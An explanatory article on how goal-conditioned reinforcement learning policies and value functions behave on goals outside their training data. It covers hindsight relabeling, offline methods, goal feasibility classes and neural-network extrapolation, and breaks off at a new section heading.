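# How goal-conditioned policies and value functions behave on goals outside their training data

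## How is an agent trained to reach the goals it is given?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act in an environment. In the simplest case, the agent has a single task. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning adds an input that describes the goal, so that one trained network can handle many tasks. For example, a robot arm receives target coordinates for a box and pushes the box there, or a simulated walker receives a location in a maze and walks to it. Training can cover only some of the possible goals. How the agent acts when given any other goal depends on what its networks learned to output and which examples they learned from.

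### States, goals and rewards

At each time step, the agent observes a state s, such as the joint angles of a robot arm and the position of a box. It takes an action a, such as a small movement of the gripper, and the environment moves to the next state s′. The goal g stays fixed throughout an attempt, called an episode. A goal can be a complete state or only part of one, such as the box's position, in which case a known function m(s) extracts that part from the state. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to push, slide and lift objects, and counted a push as a success if the box ended less than 7 cm from its target.

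The usual reward is sparse, meaning that it carries no information until the agent succeeds:

r(s, g) = 1 if the distance between m(s) and g is at most δ, otherwise 0

Here δ is the threshold. Many papers subtract 1 from this reward, so the agent receives −1 per step until it reaches the goal and 0 while it stays there. Agents discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1. Over an unlimited horizon, subtracting 1 from every step therefore lowers every behaviour's total discounted reward by the same amount, 1/(1 − γ), so the two versions rank behaviours identically.

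A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) gives the probability of each action in state s when the goal is g. A goal-conditioned value function V(s, g) estimates the discounted sum of rewards the agent will collect from s while pursuing g. The action value Q(s, a, g) is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action a. If the reward is −1 per step and there is no discounting or randomness, the best possible V(s, g) is minus the length of the shortest path from s to g. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of test tasks and datasets, takes this result from earlier work.

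Discounting makes this scale nonlinear. The best value for a goal d steps away becomes −(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that is about −63 for a goal 100 steps away, −99.3 for one 500 steps away, and −100 for an infeasible goal, one that no behaviour can reach. So a distant goal and an infeasible one have nearly the same true value, even before learning adds any error.

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea of a single value function for all goals. An earlier system, Horde, kept a separate value function for each goal in a discrete set. Schaul and colleagues replaced these with one network, V(s, g; θ), where θ stands for the network's parameters. They reasoned that nearby goals have similar values, just as nearby states do, so a network that takes the goal as an input could use this similarity to estimate values for goals outside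 its training set. Unlike Horde, which had no function for a goal outside its set, such a network returns a number for any goal that fits its input format, whether or not the data support that number.

### Hindsight relabeling

Sparse rewards make learning slow, because an untrained agent may never reach its goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrated this with a row of n bits, where each action flips one bit and the goal is a particular pattern. A standard deep reinforcement learning method could solve the task only up to 13 bits, but with hindsight relabeling it could solve up to 50.

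An attempt that misses its goal still shows how to reach the states it passed through. Suppose an arm is meant to move a puck to g, but its actions a₁ to a₄ take the puck through states s₁ to s₅, none of which is g. Relabeling copies each recorded step, replaces the goal with a later state from the same attempt, and recomputes the reward. Each number in the table is the reward for one training example, in the version that subtracts 1 per step.

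| Recorded step | Goal g (original) | Goal s₂ | Goal s₃ | Goal s₄ | Goal s₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁, a₁ → s₂ | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| s₂, a₂ → s₃ | −1 | | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| s₃, a₃ → s₄ | −1 | | | 0 | −1 |
| s₄, a₄ → s₅ | −1 | | | | 0 |

One failed attempt has yielded fourteen examples, four with the original goal and ten with new goals. Four of those ten record a success. The table computes the reward from the state after the action, as *Hindsight Experience Replay* does. OGBench uses the state before the action, which shifts every value by one step. The simplest variant, "final", uses only the last column of the table. For each step, "future" picks a few later states at random as goals. It worked best with four or eight goals per step, and it was the only variant that came close to solving the sliding task. Neither variant fills the empty cells, where the goal is a state the agent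 has already reached, or pairs a state with a goal from another attempt.

Relabeling is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not how the environment responds to them. It requires an off-policy learning method, which can learn from actions chosen for another purpose.

Relabeling also introduces a bias in environments with chance events. *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Schroecker and Isbell, 2020) shows this with a grid on which the agent must walk around a cliff while noise sometimes pushes it sideways. When the agent falls, relabeling gives that attempt a different goal, so the true goal appears only in attempts that survived. The agent therefore underestimates the chance of falling and learns a shorter, riskier path. This error affects familiar goals as much as unfamiliar ones. It matters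 less in deterministic environments, which include most tasks used before OGBench.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Much of the research on unfamiliar goals uses an offline dataset, a fixed set of recorded trajectories. The learner sees what happened after the recorded actions but cannot try any others. Four families of methods recur.

Goal-conditioned imitation is the simplest. It treats every recorded action as a correct answer to the question of how to reach a state that came later in the same trajectory, and it adjusts the policy to maximize

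J(π) = E[ log π(a | s, g) ]

where E is an average over recorded pairs (s, a) and over goals g drawn from the states that followed s. In the example above, the pair of state s₂ and goal s₅ gets the answer a₂. Papers call the method goal-conditioned behavioral cloning (GCBC) or goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL). It needs no value function, but it also has no notion of a better or worse route. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Goal-conditioned Supervised Learning and Its Connection to Offline RL*, trained it on random movements of a point in a plane, and the resulting policy reached its goals by detours, since a winding trajectory that ends at the goal counts as much as a straight one.

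Weighted imitation repairs this with the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state:

A(s, a, g) = Q(s, a, g) − V(s, g)

In practice researchers often estimate it from one recorded step, as r + γV(s′, g) − V(s, g). Take a state 10 steps from the goal, with accurate values and no discounting. A step that brings the agent to a distance of 9 has an advantage of −1 − 9 + 10 = 0, and a step that takes it out to 11 has −1 − 11 + 10 = −2. The policy then maximizes

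J(π) = E[ exp(β · A(s, a, g)) · log π(a | s, g) ]

With β = 1, the good step has a weight of 1 and the bad one a weight of about 0.14. Yang and colleagues' method, weighted GCSL (WGCSL), multiplies this weight by two more factors. The first gives less weight to goals further ahead in the trajectory. The second reduces the weight of examples below an advantage threshold, which rises during training until only the top 20% keep their full weight. The threshold is used because data often contain several good routes to a goal. If some trajectories pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a policy that averages them hits the obstacle.

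Both the advantage and the remaining methods need a value function, and the standard way to learn one is temporal-difference learning. After each recorded step, it moves Q(s, a, g) towards a target, r + γQ(s′, a′, g), where a′ is the action that the current policy would take next. The target itself contains an estimate, and learning one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. In the example with goal s₅, suppose there is no discounting and rewards are computed as in OGBench. Every step that starts away from the goal then gets a reward of −1, including the last one, from s₄ to s₅. The value of s₅ is 0, so s₄ gets −1, then s₃ gets −2, and so on back to −4 at s₁. Because each update needs only a single step, values can also cross from one trajectory to another where the two meet. This makes stitching possible, which means reaching a goal by joining pieces of trajectories that were never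 recorded as one. However, values for distant goals depend on a long chain of estimates, and Ke, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that errors can accumulate along it.

There is a second difficulty, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out to fix. The network learns Q only for recorded actions, but the target asks for the value of whatever action the policy now prefers. The policy looks for high values, so it drifts towards untried actions whose values happen to be too high, and bootstrapping then spreads the error to earlier states. An agent that could act in the environment would try such an action and correct the estimate. An offline learner cannot. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) therefore adds a pessimistic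 penalty. Kumar and colleagues wrote it for a single task. With the goal added, the learner minimizes

α · E[ log Σₓ exp Q(s, x, g) − Q(s, a, g) ] + ½ · E[ ( r + γQ(s′, a′, g) − Q(s, a, g) )² ]

where a is the recorded action and x runs over all possible actions. The second part is ordinary temporal-difference learning. The first contains a soft version of a maximum, so it lowers whichever actions currently have the highest values and raises the recorded one. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is very likely to lie at or below its true value in every state in the dataset. The pessimism concerns actions. Their guarantee was never about goals, since their setting had none. Papers on goal-conditioned agents usually write CQL+HER for the combination with hindsight relabeling, and DDPG+HER for the version without a penalty, in which one network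 learns Q and a second learns to output the action that Q rates highest.

Expectile value learning avoids untried actions altogether. It goes back to Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, and rests on a lopsided squared error:

ℓ(u) = |κ − 1(u < 0)| · u²

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With κ = 0.5 the best fit to a set of numbers is their mean. With κ = 0.9 the loss punishes an estimate nine times as heavily for lying below a number as for lying above it, and the fit moves up. Suppose that the data contain two equally common actions in some state, one worth −4 and the other −10. The mean is −7, the fit at κ = 0.9 is −4.6, and as κ approaches 1 the fit approaches −4, the value of the better action. The learner gets close to the best recorded action without ever asking about an unrecorded one. The goal-conditioned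 version that uses only V, called GCIVL, minimizes

L(V) = E[ ℓ( r(s, g) + γV(s′, g) − V(s, g) ) ]

In random environments, GCIVL's values come out too high because it cannot distinguish a good action from a lucky outcome. The related method GCIQL also learns Q. It fits V to the upper range of Q over recorded actions, and fits Q to the average of r + γV(s′, g), in which good and bad luck cancel. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still teaches the original single-task method, and Ke and colleagues build their planner on GCIVL.

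For this kind of training, Park and colleagues draw some goals from later in the same trajectory, as imitation does, but they can also use the current state itself or a random state from anywhere in the dataset. There may be no recorded trajectory from s to a random goal, in which case bootstrapping provides the only guidance.

A value function does not choose actions, so a further step has to derive a policy from it. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wibault, Goldie and colleagues, 2026) describes offline learning in general as these two stages, value learning followed by policy extraction. GCIVL extracts its policy by weighted imitation, using V(s′, g) − V(s, g) in place of the advantage. GCIQL mostly trains the policy to output actions with a high Q, while a second term keeps them close to the recorded actions. An agent of this type can therefore have accurate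 values and a poor policy, or the reverse.

### Ensembles, goal embeddings and latent planners

An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same function from the same data but start from different random parameters. Kostrikov and colleagues take the lower of two Q estimates, which counters overestimation. When Ke and colleagues use an ensemble, they take the minimum over its value networks. In *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) use the mean as the value and the standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty, arguing that the networks disagree more where data are scarce.

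A goal embedding is the vector that a learned encoder produces from a goal. Schaul and colleagues learned such embeddings from a table of known values, with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They split the table into a short vector for each row and each column, so that multiplying a row's vector by a column's vector reproduces the entry where they meet. They then trained one network to output the row vectors from states and another to output the column vectors from goals. Other methods compare embeddings by a learned distance. Quasimetric RL (QRL), one of the methods in OGBench, learns an encoder under which the distance from state to goal approximates the number of steps between them. For continuous actions, it also learns a model that predicts the next state's embedding from the current embedding and an action.

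QRL uses that model to train a policy. A latent planner uses such a model when choosing actions. It simulates candidate actions and picks those whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal embedding, so this distance replaces the value function.

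## In what ways can a goal be unfamiliar?

Researchers call a goal out-of-distribution (OOD) if it rarely or never appeared in training. Some apply the term to a pair of state and goal instead. In their 2023 work on unseen goals, Yang and colleagues count a test as OOD when its pairs of starting state and goal follow a different distribution from the training pairs. By that definition, a task can be OOD even if the agent has trained on its goal thousands of times, as long as the agent starts from somewhere new. The label also covers both a goal right next to a known one and a goal that no agent could reach. More data would help with only some of these cases.

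### Seven cases in one small world

For example, a robot might be in a building with two rooms separated by a locked door. The key is on the floor of the left room. The robot can pick up the key but can never put it down, and the door opens only if the robot is holding the key. Each goal is an overhead picture of the building that shows where the robot is and whether it is holding the key.

The agent learns from 20-step recordings, and relabeling uses later states in the same recording as goals. In half the recordings, the robot moves around the left room, sometimes with the key. In the other half, it starts in the right room, already holding the key. Both halves include the open doorway, but the robot never crosses between rooms or enters the far corner of the right room.

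| Kind of goal | Example | Reachable? | What training lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, but between known goals | 1.5 m from the west wall, when the recordings contain 1 m and 2 m | Yes | Only this exact picture |
| Outside the region covered | The far corner of the right room | Yes | The whole area |
| Familiar, from an unfamiliar start | A spot just right of the door, when the robot stands just left of it with the key | Yes | This pair of start and goal |
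| Farther off than any trained on | The opposite end of the left room, 30 steps away | Yes | Any pair so far apart |
| A real state out of reach from here | The robot without the key, when it already holds the key | No | A recording of the trip, which is impossible |
| A "state" that cannot exist | The robot in the middle of a wall | No, from anywhere | The picture itself, which no recording could supply |
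| A known state rendered differently | A familiar spot, but with a blue floor instead of a grey one | Yes | The colour |

In a continuous world, almost every test goal is new in the first sense, since a robot rarely stops at exactly the same point twice. Papers usually call such a goal in-distribution (IID), meaning it comes from the same distribution as the training goals. A goal can also be unfamiliar in several ways at once. For a robot in the left room, the far corner of the right room is a new goal, part of a new pair, and probably farther away than any training goal.

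An unfamiliar start is easy to miss because a list of the visited states does not reveal it. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) defines this case exactly. When several policies each collect their own trajectories, one can build a single policy β from the pooled data that chooses actions in each state as often as the data contain them. β visits states in the same proportions as the original policies did, but it can switch from one policy's route to another's, so it connects states that no single trajectory connects. To define combinatorial generalization, Ghugare and colleagues compare an agent's success on the start-goal pairs that β produces with its success on the pairs in the original trajectories.

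The smallest example has five states. One policy's trajectories include the step from state 2 to state 3, and another's include the step from 3 to 4, but no trajectory goes from 2 to 4. Even unlimited data from the same two policies would never pair state 2 with state 4 as the goal.

### Feasible and infeasible goals

An agent might reach the far corner even without enough practice, but no amount of practice will let it drop the key or stand inside a wall. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) classifies goals by whether they can be reached at all. The paper studies planning agents with a generator, a network that proposes states to aim for, but its definitions apply to a goal from any source.

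Let D(s, g) be the number of steps that a policy π takes from state s until it first satisfies goal g. The goal is τ-feasible from s under π if

p( D(s, g) ≤ τ ) > 0

In words, the policy has some chance of reaching the goal within τ steps. With unlimited time, each goal that describes a single state falls into one of three classes:

- G.0: some policy can reach the goal from s.
- G.1: the goal is no state of this world, so no policy can reach it from anywhere.
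- G.2: the goal is a real state, but no policy can reach it from s.

A state with the robot inside the wall is a G.1 goal. A state in which the robot doesn't have the key is a G.0 goal until the robot picks up the key, and a G.2 goal from then on. A G.2 goal can therefore look entirely familiar, since the agent may have been in that state a moment ago. In a thesis on the same work, Zhao (2025) notes that G.2 goals are easy to overlook because they exist only in certain environments. Zhao and colleagues built an environment that has them, a grid on which the agent collects a sword and a shield before it fights a monster and can't drop either one. If the agent takes the sword first, it can no longer reach any state in which it has nothing or only the shield.

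A G.1 goal can look plausible too. In the same grid world, it might show the agent surrounded by deadly lava. Other G.1 goals are plainly absurd, such as one that shows no agent at all. In one experiment, about 3% of the generator's proposals were G.1 goals and about 5% were G.2 goals.

The first four kinds of goal in the table all belong to G.0, so these classes do not measure familiarity. The goal with the blue floor is G.0 if success depends on the robot's position, but G.1 if the success test compares pixels, since no state of a grey-floored building matches a blue picture.

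Feasibility also depends on the time limit. The far end of the left room is 30 steps away, so it belongs to G.0 but is infeasible within τ = 20. Failing to reach a goal within 20 steps therefore doesn't show that it is impossible to reach. A goal counts as 20-feasible even if the chance of reaching it is tiny. For example, if only one sequence of 20 moves leads to the goal and each step has four possible directions, a policy that moves at random succeeds about once in a trillion attempts.

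Feasibility also depends on how much of a state the goal specifies. If the goal specifies the robot's position but nothing about the key, the robot can still reach a spot beside the west wall after picking up the key. Zhao and colleagues prove that, in general, a goal that several states satisfy is infeasible only if all of those states are infeasible.

### What relabeling covers

If a dataset has 100 trajectories of 101 states each, and all the states are different, the first state in each trajectory has 100 later states that can serve as its goal, the second has 99, and so on. This gives 101 × 100 / 2 = 5,050 pairs per trajectory and 505,000 in total. The dataset's 10,100 states form 10,100 × 10,099, or about 102 million, ordered pairs, so relabeling with later states of the same trajectory covers about 0.5% of them, even if the learner goes through every possible choice.

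For N trajectories of L states, the share is (L − 1) / (2(NL − 1)), or roughly 1/(2N). Ten times as many trajectories of the same length would yield ten times as many training pairs, but the share would fall to 0.05%. Shorter trajectories also lower the share if the total number of steps stays the same. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built datasets with episodes of 91, 64, 32 and 16 steps, each totaling about 3 million steps. Going from 91 steps to 16 cuts the share nearly sixfold. The hardest trips in their world, which has two rooms joined by a door, take around 90 steps, so the shortest episodes contain no example of them. Random movement also leaves out long trips, because the agent stays near its starting point. In a world 64 pixels wide, the two most distant points of a random trajectory were about 10 pixels apart on average, compared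 with 28 for trajectories that kept to a rough direction.

The 0.5% counts exact pairs and somewhat overstates the gap. Where trajectories cross or run close together, one pair can stand in for its neighbours. Some missing pairs are also infeasible, so no trajectory could contain them.

If relabeling may also use earlier states of the same trajectory, coverage doubles to 1%. Some of the added pairs belong to G.2, such as a state where the robot has the key paired with a goal from before it picked the key up. Drawing goals at random from the whole dataset makes all 102 million pairs available. This adds distant pairs, pairs that span two trajectories, and many more G.2 pairs. In the sword-and-shield world, for instance, it can pair a state from an episode that found the sword first with a goal from an episode that found the shield first.

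Datasets rarely include a demonstration of reaching a randomly chosen goal, so imitation learning usually has no example to train on, and a value function can be learned only by bootstrapping. Sobal and colleagues report that drawing goals from other trajectories did not improve generalization in their two-room world. Random goals also take up training time with distant state-goal pairs, whereas Zhao and colleagues consider nearby goals the most important to get right. In their main mixture, half of the goals come from the same episode and a quarter come at random from the whole dataset.

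Both methods take their goals from states that the agent visited, so neither can supply the far corner or the blue floor. Neither can supply a goal of class G.1 either, because a state that the agent visited must exist. Zhao and colleagues take the remaining quarter of their goals from the agent's own generator, which may propose impossible goals, but this covers only the ones it happens to produce.

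### How studies measure distance from the training data

The most direct method is to leave a region out of the training data. Yang and colleagues trained a simulated arm on pushes that began and ended on the right side of a table. They tested it on pushes from right to left (a new goal from a familiar start), from left to right (a familiar goal from a new start) and within the left side (both new). This design separates the effect of new goals from that of new starts, but not completely from that of distance, because pushes across the table tend to be longer than pushes within one side. Yang and colleagues note that goals outside the training distribution are generally farther away than goals within it.

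An average success rate over both familiar and unfamiliar goals can hide failure on the unfamiliar ones. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restricts training goals to one quadrant of the workspace and tests on all four. If the test goals are spread evenly, an agent that reaches every familiar goal and no unfamiliar one still scores 25%.

To isolate an unfamiliar start, the data must cover both the start and the goal but contain no trajectory between them. Sobal and colleagues achieved this by keeping each trajectory within a single room, whereas about 35% of the trajectories in their ordinary data passed through the door. Such gaps need checking, because Ghugare and colleagues found that D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets that was supposed to test unseen pairs of start and goal, did contain those pairs.

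Nearest-neighbour distance gives a graded measure. Fang, Yao and Cheng (2026), in *ATLAS*, took a bank of 50,000 training states and put all coordinates on a common scale. They then scored each state x on an expert's path from start to goal:

novelty(x) = average distance from x to the 50 nearest states in the bank

An episode's score is the average over its path. Fang and colleagues split each set of 200 test episodes at the median score and called the upper half OOD, so "OOD" here means only "less common than the median", however familiar the episode is. The test goals came from all episodes, not from a held-out set.

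The score can rank episodes by rarity, which a held-out region cannot do. But it is computed for each state separately, so a trip through the door gets a low score if it crosses only well-recorded areas, even if no recording contains that trip. The score also doesn't account for walls. Two points on either side of a wall have similar coordinates but may be many steps apart.

Sobal and colleagues also varied the maze layout. They trained agents on 5 to 40 layouts and measured how much a new maze differed from those by edit distance, roughly the number of wall changes needed to turn one layout into another. This separates a change of environment from a change in the type of task. Every method except a latent planner did worse as the distance grew. However, some edits matter much more than others. A small edit that blocks the only door between two halves of a maze makes half of it unreachable,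 while several edits in an unused corner may not change any route.

Other studies take the start and goal from trajectories that a different behaviour policy produced. *stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested DINO-WM, a latent planner with a pre-trained image encoder, on Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. DINO-WM succeeded on 94% of tasks from expert trajectories and 12% of tasks from random ones. The *stable-worldmodel-v1* protocol for recorded data takes the start and goal from the same trajectory and limits the number of steps between them, which guarantees that the task is feasible. The original *DINO-WM* paper (2024) also chose Push-T goals that were feasible within 25 steps. These tests contain no G.1 or G.2 goals. They also cannot show whether the start or the goal caused a failure, because both come from the unfamiliar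 trajectory.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) changed the colour, size or shape of one object at a time in *stable-worldmodel*, a later and larger version of the same platform. Only a new colour is purely a change of rendering, because a block of a different size or shape also moves differently when the agent pushes it. Even a new colour alters the agent's view of its current state as well as the goal picture. When the researchers recoloured the agent, the success rate of LeWM, another latent planner, fell from 50.8% to 12%.

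Both versions of the paper report 18% for DINO-WM with a recoloured agent. The first version compares this with 94% in the unchanged scene and the second with 20%, so the new colour appears to lower the result by 76 points in the first version and by 2 points in the second. The most likely explanation is that the colour tests also used harder starts and goals than the expert tasks, on which LeWM reached 94% too. If so, the harder starts and goals caused most of DINO-WM's drop from 94%, and the colour caused very little of it.

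## What does a neural network output for a goal it has not seen?

Training constrains a value network's output only near the goals in the data. Further away, the output depends on the network's architecture and the weights that training produced. Studies of ordinary prediction tasks have found that the output often either continues in a straight line or drifts towards a constant.

An agent stands at s = 5 on a line, and each step moves it one unit and gives a reward of −1. Without discounting, the true value is V(s, g) = −|s − g|. The training goals are spread evenly between 0 and 3, so their true values are g − 5, rising from −5 to −2. The true value keeps rising until g = 5, where the agent stands, and then falls, but no training goals lie in the range where it falls.

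### Continuing in a straight line

The best-studied networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As the input moves in a straight line, each unit in a one-layer network adds at most one bend to the output. Even a deep network has finitely many bends, so its output must eventually follow a straight line, though this doesn't tell us how far the input must move first.

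Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that it happens almost at once. They trained networks of various depths and widths on simple functions, then fitted straight lines to the outputs along thousands of random directions outside the training range. The fit, R², was always above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. They also proved a version of this for a two-layer ReLU network that is infinitely wide and learns in infinitesimal steps. At a distance t from the origin in direction v, as t grows,

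f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β · h

for any further distance h > 0. The slope β depends on the direction and the training data, and the remaining error in the slope shrinks like 1/t.

On the line, extending the formula g − 5 gives the correct value at g = 4. At g = 8 it gives +3, but the true value is −3, and no value can exceed 0, the value of already being at the goal. At g = 50 it gives +45 instead of −45.

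The extrapolated values also rank actions in the wrong order. Suppose the data include the states from 4 to 6, each with the same training goals. The network then learns g − s. For goal 8, this gives 4 at s = 4, 3 at s = 5 and 2 at s = 6. From s = 5, a step left has an advantage of −1 + 4 − 3 = 0, and a step right has an advantage of −1 + 2 − 3 = −2. Weighted imitation would therefore favour the step left, away from the goal.

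Continuing in a straight line gives the correct output for some functions. Xu and colleagues' networks extrapolated linear functions well when the training inputs lay in all directions from the origin, but much worse when some coordinates were fixed or had only one sign. The networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions but succeeded, with suitable training settings, on a sum of absolute values, which is straight along every ray from the origin. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a ReLU network to extrapolate correctly: the function must consist of straight pieces, and every bend must lie inside the training region. The line example meets the first condition but not the second.

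More starting states could therefore help as much as more goals. If the agent had also trained from states between 0 and 3, some goals would have been to its right, and the training data would have included the bend at g = s. A ReLU network can represent the whole function exactly, as −max(0, s − g) − max(0, g − s), although training may not find that solution.

Other types of unit behave differently. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on x² between −3 and 3. With sigmoid units, which are bounded, the output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the target was only 9 at the edge of the data. With GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, 14 of 15 networks kept growing on both sides. One returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the target was 40,000. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, also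 found an exception for inputs near the origin, where an infinitely wide ReLU network can extrapolate quadratically.

### Drifting towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied networks with high-dimensional inputs, mostly images but also text. They used eight datasets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The more easily the classifier could tell them apart, the closer the main network's outputs came to the constant prediction with the lowest average loss on the training data. For squared error, this is the mean of the training labels.

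Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers. The weights of a trained layer respond mainly to the few directions that the signals from training inputs occupy. An unfamiliar input produces signals that lie partly outside those directions, so the signals shrink from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the remaining output was close to the best guess that ignores the input.

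On the line, the mean training value is −3.5. At g = 8 the true value is −3, so this constant is nearly right by luck. At g = 50 the network would still output −3.5, although the true value is −45. The constant depends on which examples the agent trained on. Relabeling with later states of the same trajectory uses only trips the agent completed, so a network that drifts toward the constant would give a very distant goal the value of an ordinary successful trip.

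Even an accurate constant doesn't help the agent choose an action. If the network outputs −3.5 for goal 8 from every state, every step has the same advantage, −1 − 3.5 + 3.5 = −1, whether it leads toward the goal or away from it.

Whether drift is safe depends on what the outputs represent. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned 1 point for classifying an image correctly, lost 4 for classifying it wrongly, and got 0 for abstaining. As the images became noisier, the outputs of a network trained to predict these rewards drifted towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often. A network trained to name the class directly almost never abstained. A goal-reaching agent usually has no option like abstaining.

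Outputs don't always drift toward the constant. Images altered to fool a digit classifier moved its outputs away from it. Speckled noise in photographs had the same effect on a network that estimated people's ages, which gave higher ages as the noise increased, possibly because it treated uneven texture as wrinkles. In both cases the networks' internal signals grew instead of shrinking. Kang and colleagues left Q-learning and imitation learning to future work, so applying their result to value functions goes beyond what they tested. Temporal-difference learning differs from their setting because its training targets contain the network's own estimates.

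### Which pattern to expect

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) identified layer normalization as one design choice that separates the two patterns. Layer normalization rescales the signals in a layer to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes their overall size. The paper proved that, for infinitely wide networks, one such step anywhere in the network keeps the average output over random initializations bounded, whatever the training data. Without it, some datasets make the output grow without limit.

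Small networks behaved as the theory predicts. When trained on straight, quadratic and wave-shaped data, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend from the edge of the data, while networks with one normalization step soon levelled off. In a test on real data, networks trained on proteins with a small surface area and tested on larger ones had an R² of 0.50 with normalization and 0.31 without, although the two scores were almost equal on proteins of familiar size. A bounded output can still be wrong, for example when it levels off but the true function is a straight line.

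Rocha and colleagues expect a network's output to grow without limit when the network has few inputs, no normalization and an unrestricted output, and to drift towards a constant when its inputs are high-dimensional. If they are right, a network that receives the goal as two coordinates is more likely to continue a trend, and one that receives an image is more likely to drift towards a constant. Many agents fall in between because they receive a few goal coordinates along with a long description of the robot's state, and neither line of research tested that mixture.

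### How the form of the value function limits its outputs

So far the value function has been a plain network that takes the state and goal together, with nothing to keep its output from exceeding 0. A designer could clip positive outputs to 0, but the +3 at g = 8 would then become 0, which is still the value of a goal already reached.

Hong, Yang and Agrawal (2022), in *Bilinear value networks*, split the network into two parts:

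Q(s, a, g) = f(s, a) · φ(s, g)

Each part outputs a vector, and the dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The first part captures what an action does in a state, which is the same for every goal, and the second captures where to go from that state to reach the goal. Schaul and colleagues' earlier product, f(s, a) · φ(g), leaves the state out of the goal part and did worse in Hong and colleagues' tests.

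The line example shows why the earlier product is restrictive. If we ignore actions, the two-entry vectors f(s) = (−s, 1) and φ(g) = (1, g) fit the one-sided training data perfectly, because their dot product is g − s. But they give +3 at g = 8, where the correct value is −3. Reproducing −|s − g| exactly for every pair among n positions requires vectors with n entries. Making φ depend on the state as well removes this restriction, but the value still has no upper limit.

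Multiplication can also make extrapolation steeper. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), a survey, describes a theorem that networks which multiply their branches can follow higher-degree curves outside the data. If the state and the goal both move far away and each branch's output grows tenfold, the product grows a hundredfold, while the true distance grows only tenfold.

Hong and colleagues showed that a bilinear network learns new goals faster than a plain one. They trained a simulated arm on goals on the left and then on the right, or on goals near the centre and then further out. The bilinear network adapted faster in all these tests. When they froze f and updated only φ, it still beat the plain network, but its progress levelled off. These results measure learning after the new goals are introduced, so they don't show what either network outputs for a new goal before training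 on it.

A third form uses the distance between two embeddings. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define

V(s, g) = −‖φ₁(s) − φ₂(g)‖

with separate encoders for states and goals. This value can never exceed 0. On the line, φ₁(s) = s and φ₂(g) = g fit the training data, and if both encoders continue in a straight line, the value is exact everywhere. The formula itself supplies the bend that the data lacked.

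The same formula fails if the goal encoder's output levels off, or saturates. Suppose φ₂ follows g up to 4 and then stays at 4. From s = 5, every goal beyond 4 gets the value −1, so the network overrates goal 8 by 2 and goal 50 by 44. The value is also highest at s = 4, which is to the agent's left, away from both goals. The table compares the forms, again assuming that the data include neighbouring states.

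| Value function at s = 5 | Goal 8 | Goal 50 | Better-looking step for goal 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | −3 | −45 | Right |
| Plain network, straight continuation | +3 | +45 | Left |
| Plain network, constant output | −3.5 | −3.5 | Neither |
| f(s) · φ(g), straight continuation | +3 | +45 | Left |
| f(s) · φ(g), φ drifts to its training mean | −3.5 | −3.5 | Left |
| Distance, straight continuation | −3 | −45 | Right |
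| Distance, goal encoder stuck at 4 | −1 | −1 | Left |

In three rows of the table, the value is constant across distant goals, but only the plain network gives the agent no direction. When only the goal part is constant, the value still varies with the state and sends the agent towards a familiar place.

Experiments support the idea that the value function's form matters. Kang, Kim and Oh swapped the value networks of two methods, GCIVL and QRL. GCIVL with a plain network gave high values to places just across a maze wall from the goal, and using QRL's distance-based network reduced this error. QRL with a plain network failed to learn useful values. GCIVL with separate state and goal encoders also outperformed versions with several other forms on four datasets. But QRL's network made GCIVL worse at some manipulation tasks, and in Hong and colleagues' tests, a distance between f(s, a) and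 φ(s, g) did about as well as the product of the two.

### When a policy extrapolates correctly

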